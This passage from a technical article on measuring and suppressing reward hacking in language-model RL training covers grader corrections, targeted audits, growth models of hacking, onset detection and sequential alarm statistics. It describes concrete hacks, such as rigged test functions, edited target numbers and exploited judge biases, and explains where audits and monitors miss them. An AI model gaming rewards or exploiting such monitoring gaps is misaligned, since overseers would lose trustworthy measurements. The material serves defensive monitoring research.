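With the less accurate grader, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and the basic two-stage method do worse than using the 500 labels alone. The grader's false flags outnumber the actual hacks, and correcting for them adds more noise than its grades remove. With the best weight, 0.38, the 500 labels combined with the grader's grades are as precise as about 745 labels alone. With the more accurate grader, they are as precise as nearly 1,700.

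Two-stage grading needs fresh labels at each checkpoint because the average error depends on the hack rate, so an old estimate of it can be wrong even if the grader has not changed. If the hack rate rises to 20%, the first grader measures 20.4%, and subtracting the old error of 2.7 points gives 17.7%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 20%. Lee and colleagues prefer it because it stays valid when the share of correct responses changes, provided s and f do not. A team that can afford labels only at the start of a run therefore has to use the Rogan–Gladen correction and rely on s and f staying constant.

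### A limit on what cheap grades can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on these savings. If a cheap grader is right no more often than the model it evaluates, it can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed, however many cheap grades the team collects. The theorem holds for any unbiased estimation method when verdicts are pass-or-fail, the grader is right at least 50% of the time, and the trusted labels cover a random sample.

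A grader can agree with the true labels very often and still provide no information. If 98% of responses are not hacks, a grader that never flags anything is right 98% of the time. A grader's usefulness depends instead on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the true labels. Adding its verdicts makes n true labels as informative as at most n/(1 − ρ²) true labels alone, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the conditions of the theorem.

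For a hack rate, this means that a grader that makes more errors than there are hacks cannot save more than half the labels. This limit applies to the first grader in the table, which is wrong on 3.1% of responses when only 2% are hacks. It does not apply to the second, which is wrong on 0.7%. Under a more general version of the theorem, for graders that make fewer errors than the model, the second grader could multiply the value of the labels by up to 5.8, and the actual factor is 3.4. Cheap graders are therefore least useful just after hacking begins, when hacks are still rarer than the grader's errors.

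In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, grades from the leading models of 2024 more than doubled the value of the labels only when the evaluated model was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the other cases, the labels' value increased by a factor often well below two. Using the grader's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for models about as good as the grader.

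The limit does not apply where checking is much easier than solving. Running a hundred tests on a program is easier than writing it, so a large test suite can be right far more often than the model. A team can also skip strong grades for responses that the weak grader rejected, because a hack has to pass the weak grader. If 60% of responses pass, a check of 500 responses needs only 300 strong grades and loses no information about hacks, but it can no longer detect correct answers that the weak grader rejects.

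### Audits that change the reward

Trusted labels can also suppress hacking directly. In an audit during training, the strong grader checks some of the responses that the weak grader passed, and the training program lowers the reward for each hack the strong grader finds. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses to audit when there are too many to check.

The researchers used two environments. In the LeetCode environment, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems and can hack by writing its own test function, which the weak grader then runs. In the Countdown-Code puzzle, described in the first section, a 3-billion-parameter model can hack by changing the target number in its solution file. In both, they started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the responses were hacks and trained for 40 more steps.

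The method audits whole groups of responses, starting with those where the fewest passed the weak grader, until it has checked a set share of all passing responses (33% in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code). It starts with these groups because a hack's advantage is largest when few other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, that advantage is 3.75 if the hack is the only pass, 0.97 if eight responses pass and 0.25 if fifteen do.

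A caught hack receives a lower reward than an ordinary failure. In LeetCode, a pass receives 3.5, a failure that compiles receives 0.5 and a caught hack receives −2.5. If every pass in a group is a hack, lowering the hacks' rewards to 0.5 would make all the rewards equal, and the model would learn nothing from the group. A reward of −2.5 reverses the advantages, so the update pushes the model away from the hack.

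In LeetCode, the targeted audits brought the hack rate close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing whole groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same share of passes, left hack rates of 36% to 52% over the last ten steps. Auditing single responses at random left rates of 46% to 56%, about the same as the 53% without audits. The targeted audits also used about half as many labels, because the number of passing responses to check fell as hacking declined. In Countdown-Code, the final hack rate was 0.08% with targeted audits and 50% with random ones, in one run of each.

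The researchers also compared targeted audits with a full audit of every passing response in Countdown-Code. Accuracy on held-out problems differed by about two points or less in each of three runs, and the targeted audits used 28% of the labels.

Auditing reduced hacking only when both the penalty for caught hacks and the audit budget were large enough. When caught hacks in LeetCode received only the ordinary failure reward, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left a hack rate of 46%, no better than auditing eight random groups. Auditing 10% of passing responses left hack rates of 40% and 45% in two runs, while auditing 20% brought them below 0.3%. A team can partly test an audit plan in advance. Li and colleagues calculated whether the audited rewards would push the starting model towards hacks or away from them, and this calculation correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of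 39 runs.

Random audits can work if the training program scales up the corrections to make up for unchecked responses. In one version, the program audited each passing Countdown-Code response with 28% probability and gave a caught hack a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8, so that the average reward matched that of a full audit. This suppressed hacking, but the models ended 6 to 12 points less accurate on held-out problems than with targeted audits. Another version, which rescaled the advantages of whole groups, lost 8 to 11.5 points. Its average update also matches a full audit's, but the full audit had no such loss, so Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra randomness.

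The experiments used small models and short runs that began when hacking was already common. In both environments, the strong grader was reliable and cheap enough to run on everything, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with an expensive grader that makes mistakes.

### Samples for measuring and samples for suppressing

Targeted audits select the responses where a label is most useful, so the share of hacks among them is a poor estimate of the overall hack rate. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the responses checked in targeted audits were labeled as hacks, compared with 44% to 46% of those from randomly chosen groups. The models were similar at that point, so the difference came mostly from how the responses were chosen.

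Reweighting can remove this bias if every response had a known chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 responses pass the weak grader. Of these, 200 are in groups with few passes, and half of them are hacks. The other 800 are in groups with many passes, and 5% of them are hacks. The true share of hacks is 140 in 1,000, or 14%. A team audits 160 of the 200 and finds 80 hacks, then audits 40 of the 800 and finds 2. The raw share of hacks in the audited sample is 82 in 200, or 41%. Dividing each count by its audit probability gives 80/0.8 + 2/0.05 = 140, the true number of hacks.

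The reweighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of 2.2 points, even though it would contain about 28 hacks instead of 82. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 40 responses that represent the other 800, so finding many hacks does not by itself make the estimate precise.

Reweighting fails if some responses have no chance of selection, which happens when the budget runs out before the audits reach the groups with many passes. Hacking can spread unseen in those groups. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks received only the ordinary failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. A team that uses targeted audits should therefore set aside a separate random sample to measure the hack rate.

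The grader for that sample should also be different from any grader that affects the reward. Once a strong grader's verdicts affect the reward, the model can learn to exploit that grader's errors too. The grader's flag rate may then fall because the hacks are harder for it to catch.

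## How fast hacking spreads, and how its start is located

A check measures the hack rate at a single checkpoint. The faster that rate rises, the more hacking a team can miss between checks. After an alarm, the team needs to know when the rise began, because every checkpoint saved since then is suspect.

The *onset* of hacking is the first step t at which the hack rate H(t) reaches a stated threshold τ. Hacking usually builds up over tens or hundreds of steps, so a starting step given without a threshold is imprecise. The divergence after about 450 steps in Huang and colleagues' mathematics run and the peak at step 200 in the rubric study were read off curves without a threshold, so they can't be compared directly with the onsets below.

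### A simple growth model

Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of a hack, h/(1 − h), by the same factor, eˢ. For small s, the hack rate h then grows by about s·h(1 − h) per step. This is logistic growth. It starts slowly because few responses contain the hack, is fastest at 50%, and slows again when few other responses remain to be displaced. The number of steps from a rate h₀ to a rate h₁ is

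t = [ln(h₁/(1 − h₁)) − ln(h₀/(1 − h₀))] / s

At s = 0.05, the odds grow by about 5% per step. A hack rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, so the rate takes ln(49)/0.05, or about 78 steps, to reach 50%. It takes about 52 steps from 7%. A team that can detect a rate of 2% instead of 7% gains about 26 steps of warning.

Halving a small detectable hack rate brings detection forward by only about 14 steps (ln(2)/0.05), however small the rate already is. In the running example, where the baseline is known to be 2%, the NIST formula gives a sample size of about 480 responses for detecting a hack rate of 2% and about 1,750 for detecting 1%.

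For a hack that starts at 0.1% of responses, the model gives these onsets:

| Threshold | Onset at s = 0.05 | Onset at s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | step 46 | step 23 |
| 3% | step 69 | step 34 |
| 10% | step 94 | step 47 |
| 50% | step 138 | step 69 |
| 90% | step 182 | step 91 |

Low thresholds are also sensitive to noise, so the measured rate can easily cross one before the true rate does. If a run samples 256 responses per step, three hacks are enough to pass a 1% threshold, and a true rate of 0.3% produces three or more hacks in about 4% of steps.

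### Where the model fails

The weak point is the assumption that s is constant. Moya and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for q, the share of hacks among accepted responses. In it, q changes at a rate of q(1 − q) times the rate of change of its log-odds. Growth would be logistic if the log-odds changed at a constant rate, but that rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate, so growth slows when nearly every response passes. The rate also contains a term that grows with q, which makes hacking reinforce itself. Another term is positive when updates that favour correct responses over failures also favour hacks over correct responses. This term can also be negative enough to make hacking decline.

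How fast a hack spreads also depends on the training algorithm. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO on a single problem with two kinds of response, good and bad. When the grader makes no mistakes, the share p of rewarded responses grows at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)] to the power 1.5. The same equation describes a hack if only hacks earn the reward. A rare hack then spreads more slowly at first than in the logistic model, and halving a small starting share multiplies the time to reach 50% by about 1.4 instead of adding a fixed 14 steps.

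Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an experiment that can test this. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word, using a different word in each run. They recorded how often the word appeared before training and how many steps it took to reach half of all responses. The last column gives the value of s that the logistic model would need:

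| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to 50% | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The rare words started more slowly than they would with a constant s. The starting shares are rough: they are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in 640 responses. But even if its true share were about 0.004%, the lowest reasonably compatible with one appearance, its implied s would rise only to 0.10. Each word had only one run, and a word that fits the story badly may spread slowly for that reason alone.

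**Undiscovered hacks.** Training can only reinforce what the model samples, so in the analysis by Rad and colleagues a behaviour with zero probability never grows. A very rare hack can take many steps to appear. If its probability is 1 in 100,000 per response and the run samples 256 responses per step, it first appears after about 390 steps on average, with a standard deviation of also about 390 steps. Until it appears, every check finds nothing, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

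Several hacks can spread at once. Suppose one starts at 1% of responses and grows at s = 0.03, while another starts at 0.01% and grows at s = 0.08. After 92 steps each makes up about 12% of responses, and from then on the faster one is more common. A forecast based on the first 50 steps would have covered only the slower one. Closing loopholes during the run may not stop new hacks from appearing. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) patched exploited loopholes as training went on, but the model kept finding new ones through all 100 iterations, often by adapting the old exploit to the wording of the patch.

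**Changing curricula.** The value of s changes when a run moves on to different problems. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a writing task, the word's rate reached 50% between step 38 and step 77, depending only on how the task was scored. The rate rose fastest when a response had to meet every requirement at once, which the model almost never managed. It rose slowest when the task was hard but the model could still improve at it, because that improvement competed with the hidden reward.

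The logistic curve also always levels off at 100%, but hack rates in real runs may not get that high. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda extended coding runs on an easy dataset from 400 to 800 steps, and the hack rates hardly changed.

### Onset in 325 coding runs

The largest set of measured onsets comes from *SimHack*, published in October 2026. The researchers trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems in 325 runs, using 33 training recipes and recording more than 19 million responses. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. If a run never reaches half, they record its last step as the onset, which makes the latest onsets look earlier than they are.

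Their hack rate differs slightly from the one in the running example. When the model can write its own test function, they also count a response as a hack if the program is correct but the test function is rigged. Such a response passes both graders, so it doesn't add to the grader gap.

The onset of hacking varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For eight recipes with ten runs each, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%, with 9% for the recipe that started with the easiest problems and 45% for the one that left the most hack-prone problems until last.

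Training settings also affected hacking. Sampling more responses per problem could make it start earlier, probably because a rare hack turns up sooner in a larger sample. Changing the learning rate markedly altered how hacking developed. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in the run, when correct responses are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already found.

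This is why the initial hack rate alone does not predict the onset, and some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach 50%. In the logistic model, the time to reach 50% is inversely proportional to s but depends only logarithmically on the starting rate. A model that starts at 7% with s = 0.02 needs 129 steps to reach 50%, and one that starts at 1% with s = 0.05 needs 92. The starting rate predicts the onset better when everything else stays the same, as in the forest stories.

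The initial rate can also measure the wrong behavior. In the environment that accepts any program passing the examples in the problem statement, ordinary wrong programs were common among the false passes and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate training.

The researchers built a simulator to predict the onset of hacking without running the training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples responses using these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from a few real runs. Those effects include how much rewarding a hack on one problem raises the chance of hacking on others.

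They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because most runs never reached 50% and so shared the same last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator was hardly better than five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, which matters more than the median to a team that wants to avoid surprises.

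The simulator is useful for comparing recipes. The researchers designed new problem orders, picked four that did well in simulation and trained with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The ten small runs used about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model used about 49.

### Biases planted in a judge

Onset is harder to define when the weak grader is a language model that gives partial scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made onset measurable by building a known flaw into the grading. One judge scored each response on its merits, and another added 0.5 if the response showed a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following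 and health questions, with one of these biases per run.

Six of the eight settings led to hacking. The blessing on instruction-following tasks and the fixed format on health questions did not, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features in those settings.

The researchers located the start of hacking using two curves: the average difference between the biased and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses with the planted feature. The start is the first step where both curves, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

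| Planted bias | Task | Onset | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

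The choice of thresholds moves the onset by 4 steps in one run and by 142 in another. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A low ratio means the feature tends to go with failure, so training on the task discourages it. Within each task, a lower ratio went with a later onset, though there were only three runs per task. This pattern fits the term in Moya and colleagues' equation that links progress on the task to hacking.

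Hacking spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) within the next 100 steps. For the particular words on health questions, the share reached 20%, 40% and 60% at steps 93, 103 and 111. Both intervals give s = 0.10, so the logistic model describes this stretch well.

The exception was the fixed format, which rose from 20% at step 171 to 30% at step 311. That implies an s of only 0.003 to 0.005. The model had trouble producing the format even when the researchers asked for it directly, succeeding in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

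A larger bonus mostly changed when hacking began. Raising the bonus for particular words on health questions from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The climb from 20% to 60% took 29 steps with the smallest bonus and about 20 with the two larger ones. For the fixed format, the climb took about 140 steps at every bonus size.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches a run's logs for the onset of hacking. It has access to the prompts, the responses, the scoring criteria and the biased score, but not the clean score or the planted bias. The agent compares early and late responses, guesses what the model is exploiting, and measures how often that feature occurs at steps in between. It then narrows the range of steps around the rise until it can identify the one where hacking began.

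They compared two versions of the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four different models. They also tested two simple monitors that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged every step separately. The table adds up the errors over the six runs with hacking:

| Detector | Steps from the reference onset | Steps outside the reference range | Runs missed |
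|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Monitor without scores | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version was off by an average of 20 steps per run, and 82 of the 120 steps of total error came from the slow format run. Claude Code with the same underlying model was off by an average of 33 steps, so the search method itself probably helped. Some of the large errors came from mistaking a harmless change for the hack. For example, Claude Code with Haiku put the start of self-praise on health questions at step 158 instead of 460 because it treated longer responses as the hack.

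Comparing only the start and end of a run is not enough to locate when hacking began. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised the hacking but dated its onset to step 631, the end of the run, while the reference onset was step 116.

All six runs contained hacking, so the detectors' results don't show how often a detector would report an onset in an honest run. The planted features were also visible in the text, which makes them easier to find than, for example, a program's failure on unusual inputs.

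### Bisecting saved checkpoints

A team with a strong grader can search more directly. It takes the last checkpoint known to be clean and the first known to be hacked, checks the one halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the change must lie. Each check halves the range, so N intervals between saved checkpoints require log₂ N checks, rounded up:

| Steps to search | Checkpoint saved every | Intervals | Checks needed |
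|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 steps | 40 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 10 steps | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 step | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 steps | 5 | 3 |

The last row shows the usual case in the running example. One regular check was clean, and the next, 25 steps later, triggered the alarm. Three more checks narrow the onset to a 5-step interval.

A wrong result early in the search confines all later checks to the wrong half of the checkpoints, while one near the onset shifts the estimated onset by only a few steps. The check of 500 responses with an alarm at 16 mismatches flags an honest checkpoint 4.7% of the time. A search that checks five honest checkpoints therefore has a 21% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

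Searching for a higher threshold first is safer. With 100 responses per check and an alarm at 26 mismatches, an honest checkpoint almost never triggers the alarm, and the search finds roughly where the hack rate passed 25%. At s = 0.05, the rate passed 3% about 48 steps earlier. The team can then use its larger samples on checkpoints in that range.

Bisection also relies on the hack rate staying above the threshold after crossing it. If a hack appears, fades and returns, the search may find the later rise and miss the earlier one. Checking ten evenly spaced checkpoints first reduces this risk, but for a range of 100 intervals it raises the total from 7 checks to about 14.

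If the loophole stays open, going back to a checkpoint from before the onset only delays the hacking. At s = 0.05, a model that still hacks on 0.1% of its responses would be back at 50% after 138 steps.

### A reward that rose for 1,302 steps

In one run of the search agent from the earlier 36-question example, Verma used a reward that was the sum of five parts. One part measured how well the answer matched the correct one, and another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text. The other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. The model could score points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong.

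At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50 and the agent seemed to be searching well. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward was the cause. In a later design, the points for search behaviour counted only to the extent that the answer was correct.

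Verma sums this up as a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but also describes the progress up to step 500 as real. Accuracy had begun to fall by step 1,000 at the latest, and the run broke down at step 1,302. If the decline began after step 500 and Verma had a checkpoint for every 50 steps, four more checks could have narrowed its start to a 50-step range. Each check would have needed many hundreds of questions, because the differences in accuracy were only a few points.

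Verma also reports that training curves trailed the model's real capability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, but warns that this lag was observed in these runs and is not a constant. The suggested way to measure it is to shift one curve against the other until their correlation is highest. This works poorly when both curves rise steadily, because they correlate strongly at almost any shift. Comparing the changes from one check to the next would be more reliable, but requires frequent, precise checks. A lag of that size would be a reason not to wait for the training curve to confirm a held-out result, because at s = 0.05, a hack rate of 7% passes 50% within 52 steps.

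## False alarms from checking the same run many times

A check of 500 responses that raises an alarm at 16 mismatches gives a false alarm 4.7% of the time. The running example has 40 such checks, one every 25 steps. If their errors are independent, a run with nothing wrong has a 0.953⁴⁰ chance, about 15%, of finishing without an alarm. In general, m independent tests at level α give at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For 50 checks at the 5% level, this probability is 92%.

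The same problem arises in product experiments that track many measures at once. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, calculates that eight measures at the 5% level give a 34% chance of at least one false positive, and warns that people who notice a high false-positive rate start to discount the results. A team that has investigated several false alarms during a run may likewise discount a real one.

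### When checks share problems

Reusing the same problems can make errors at different checks dependent. If the model makes the same honest bugs on the same problems every time, every check on a fixed set gives the same count. Either all 40 checks then raise an alarm or none does, so the chance of a false alarm over the run is 4.7%. If bugs instead occur at random on any problem, the counts are independent and the chance is 85%. Most held-out sets probably fall somewhere in between.

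Reusing the same problems makes the checks dependent, so a false alarm is less likely but harder to recognise, because it tends to repeat. If the honest mismatch rate on the set happens to be 3%, each check has a 43% chance of a false alarm, and a second check will often give the same result as the first. Measuring the baseline on the same problems solves this, although any error in that baseline then affects every later check.

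Drawing new problems for each check makes the errors independent again. False alarms then usually come one at a time, and repeating the check rules out most of them. But data noise now affects the curve too.

Checks are also dependent when each one pools all the responses collected so far. Repeated analyses in clinical trials work this way, since each includes the earlier patients. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, testing at the 5% level each time gives a false positive in 14% of cases after five looks and 37% after 100, compared with 23% and 99% for independent tests.

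### Splitting the error level

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole run by the number of planned checks. A 5% limit over 40 checks becomes 0.125% per check, which raises the alarm threshold from 16 mismatches to 22. Because mismatches are whole numbers, the actual false-alarm rate is lower: 0.06% per check and no more than 2.4% over the run.

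This reduces a single check's power to detect a 3% hack rate from 98% to 76%. If the rate stays at 3%, the chance of an alarm by the second check is 94%, so a miss usually delays the alarm by only one interval. The loss of power is greater for lower hack rates. For a 1% rate, power drops from 43% to about 5%.

The guarantee holds however the errors depend on one another, so it also covers reused problems, but it requires a planned number of checks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant level can control the overall error of a test with no fixed end. A level that shrinks over time, such as 5%/(j(j + 1)) at check number j, can control it because the levels never add up to more than 5%. In the running example, the threshold would rise from 18 mismatches at the first check to 26 at the fortieth, and the power to detect a 3% hack rate would fall from 94%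 to 45%.

### Spending the error over time

An error-spending rule sets how much of the 5% a team may use up by each point in the run. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two functions that the statisticians Lan and DeMets proposed. With t as the completed share of the planned checks and Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, they are:

- Pocock-like: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
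- O'Brien–Fleming-like: 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t))

| Share of planned checks completed | Error spent, Pocock-like | Error spent, O'Brien–Fleming-like |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Both keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, even if a team changes the number or timing of its checks during the run, as long as those changes don't depend on the results. Adding a check because the last count looked high can push the rate above 5%.

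Using more of the allowed error at early checks leaves less for the final analysis. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied both rules to a cancer trial, which needed 838 patients with the Pocock rule and 702 with O'Brien–Fleming. O'Brien–Fleming, which saves most of the error for late checks, suits a trial because the final analysis includes all the data. That reason doesn't apply to a training run, where a hack that starts at step 200 of 1,000 can waste the remaining 800 steps. A better default is to spread the error roughly evenly over the run, with more at the stages where earlier runs of the same recipe began to hack.

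Trials also gain power from the overlap between analyses. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that ten looks at accumulating data can each use a significance level of 1.07% and keep the overall error at 5%. A Bonferroni correction would allow only 0.5% per look. Checks on fresh responses gain almost nothing this way. With 40 independent checks, each could use 0.128% instead of Bonferroni's 0.125%.

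### Confidence sequences

A team may also want to stop grading as soon as the answer looks clear. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds only for a sample size chosen in advance, so it can't be relied on when the team stops this way. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every response, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so its guarantee holds no matter when or why the team stops.

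These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula whose margin is ±9.1 points for a pass rate measured on 500 responses, compared with ±4.4 for an ordinary interval when the pass rate is near 50%. They recommend more elaborate versions that stay within twice the ordinary width. Mismatch rates near 2% need a version that adapts to the measured variance, which they also provide.

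The corresponding test keeps a running measure of the evidence against the honest model. If the model is honest, the expected value of this measure is at most 1, no matter when the team stops. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this kind of test to evaluate language models when labels are costly.

Anytime-valid tests can have much less power than fixed-sample tests. In one example in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), a fixed-sample test had 90% power and a standard anytime-valid test had 44%. Standard anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the fixed test's power. The paper's method, which predicts what the fixed test would conclude with the full sample, reached 91% power with a maximum sample about 2% larger. *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference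 with optional stopping* (2026) finds that a common rule for planning sample size overshoots, giving 86% to 88% power when the target is 80%, because it ignores the chance of stopping early.

Schultzberg reports that Spotify almost always uses tests with planned looks for data that arrive in batches, because they have more power. Checks of a training run also produce data in batches. A confidence sequence is more useful within a single check, where a team can grade responses in random order and stop once the interval lies entirely above or below the rate they care about.

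The sequence by Howard and colleagues estimates the average rate so far, so a hack that appears late in a run barely raises it. After 20 checks at 2% and one at 5%, the average is only 2.14%. Methods designed for monitoring can detect late changes better. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model. In a test where a question-answering model started to receive harder prompts, this shortened the average time to an alarm, and the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

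### CUSUM

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates evidence across checks without letting a long honest period hide a later change. To detect a rise in the mismatch rate from 2% to 7%, it works as follows:

1. Score each response by the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at 7% than at 2%. A mismatch scores ln(0.07/0.02), or +1.25. Any other response scores ln(0.93/0.98), or −0.052.
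2. Add the scores from each check to a running total. If the total is below zero, set it to zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

An honest response lowers the total by 0.026 on average, and a response at the 7% rate raises it by 0.039. Without the reset, 4,000 honest responses would bring the total to about −105, and getting back to zero would take about 2,700 responses at the 7% rate.

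Suppose each check has 200 responses and the threshold is 6.9. A check with 4 mismatches scores −5.3, so the total stays at zero. If the next three checks have 9, 12 and 10 mismatches, the total rises to 1.3, then 6.5, then 9.0, which triggers the alarm. A single check would need 14 mismatches to trigger it alone.

### Run length and delay

CUSUM has no planned end, so its false alarms are usually measured by the *average run length*, the average number of checks before a false alarm if the model stays honest. Setting the threshold to the natural logarithm of the desired run length guarantees an average at least that long. For 1,000 checks, the threshold is ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

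In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden derived a lower limit on the delay of any procedure with a given run length. Lorden measured the average delay in the worst case, over every possible starting point and every possible history before it. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the limit for long run lengths is approximately

delay in checks ≈ ln(average run length) / information per check

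and CUSUM approaches it. The information is the average score after the change, which in this example is 0.039 nats per response (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). With 200 responses per check, each check carries 7.8 nats, so the delay is 6.9/7.8, or about one check. With 20 responses, it is about nine checks.

CUSUM helps most when checks are small. With 20 responses per check, a rule that looks at each check separately needs a threshold of 4 mismatches to average at least 1,000 checks between false alarms. At a mismatch rate of 7%, a check reaches that threshold only 4.7% of the time, so detection takes about 21 checks on average, compared with nine for CUSUM. In the running example, a check of 500 responses provides about 8 nats of evidence for a rise from 2% to 5%, which is enough to detect most such hacks in a single check without CUSUM.

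The bound is asymptotic, so it is accurate only when the run length and the delay are large. For 200 responses per check, it gives a delay of 0.9 checks, although no alarm can come before the first check is complete. About 54% of such changes trigger an alarm at the first check and about 90% by the second.

A rule with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm at the first check half the time, and otherwise at check 1,999, also averages 1,000 checks. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies a stronger guarantee, under which the chance of a false alarm by check t is at most t divided by the target run length. For a target of 1,000 checks, CUSUM with a threshold of ln(1,000) satisfies this guarantee if the baseline is correct and the responses are independent. An honest run with 40 checks would then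 have at most a 4% chance of raising an alarm.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

CUSUM's optimality depends on specifying both rates in advance. With scores designed for a rise to 7%, a rise to only 4% gives an average score of almost zero, so the total has no upward trend and the alarm may take a very long time. Scores designed for 4% would fix this, but each response would provide only 0.008 nats, and the bound would rise from about 180 responses to 870. A drift in honest bugs makes false alarms more frequent.

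Experiments on other kinds of change show that real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for detecting the start of a false claim in a language model's output, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed a simple normal distribution took 41 tokens. Detectors with learned scores caught less than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Itkin's main explanation is that the learned scores captured less than a quarter of the available information.

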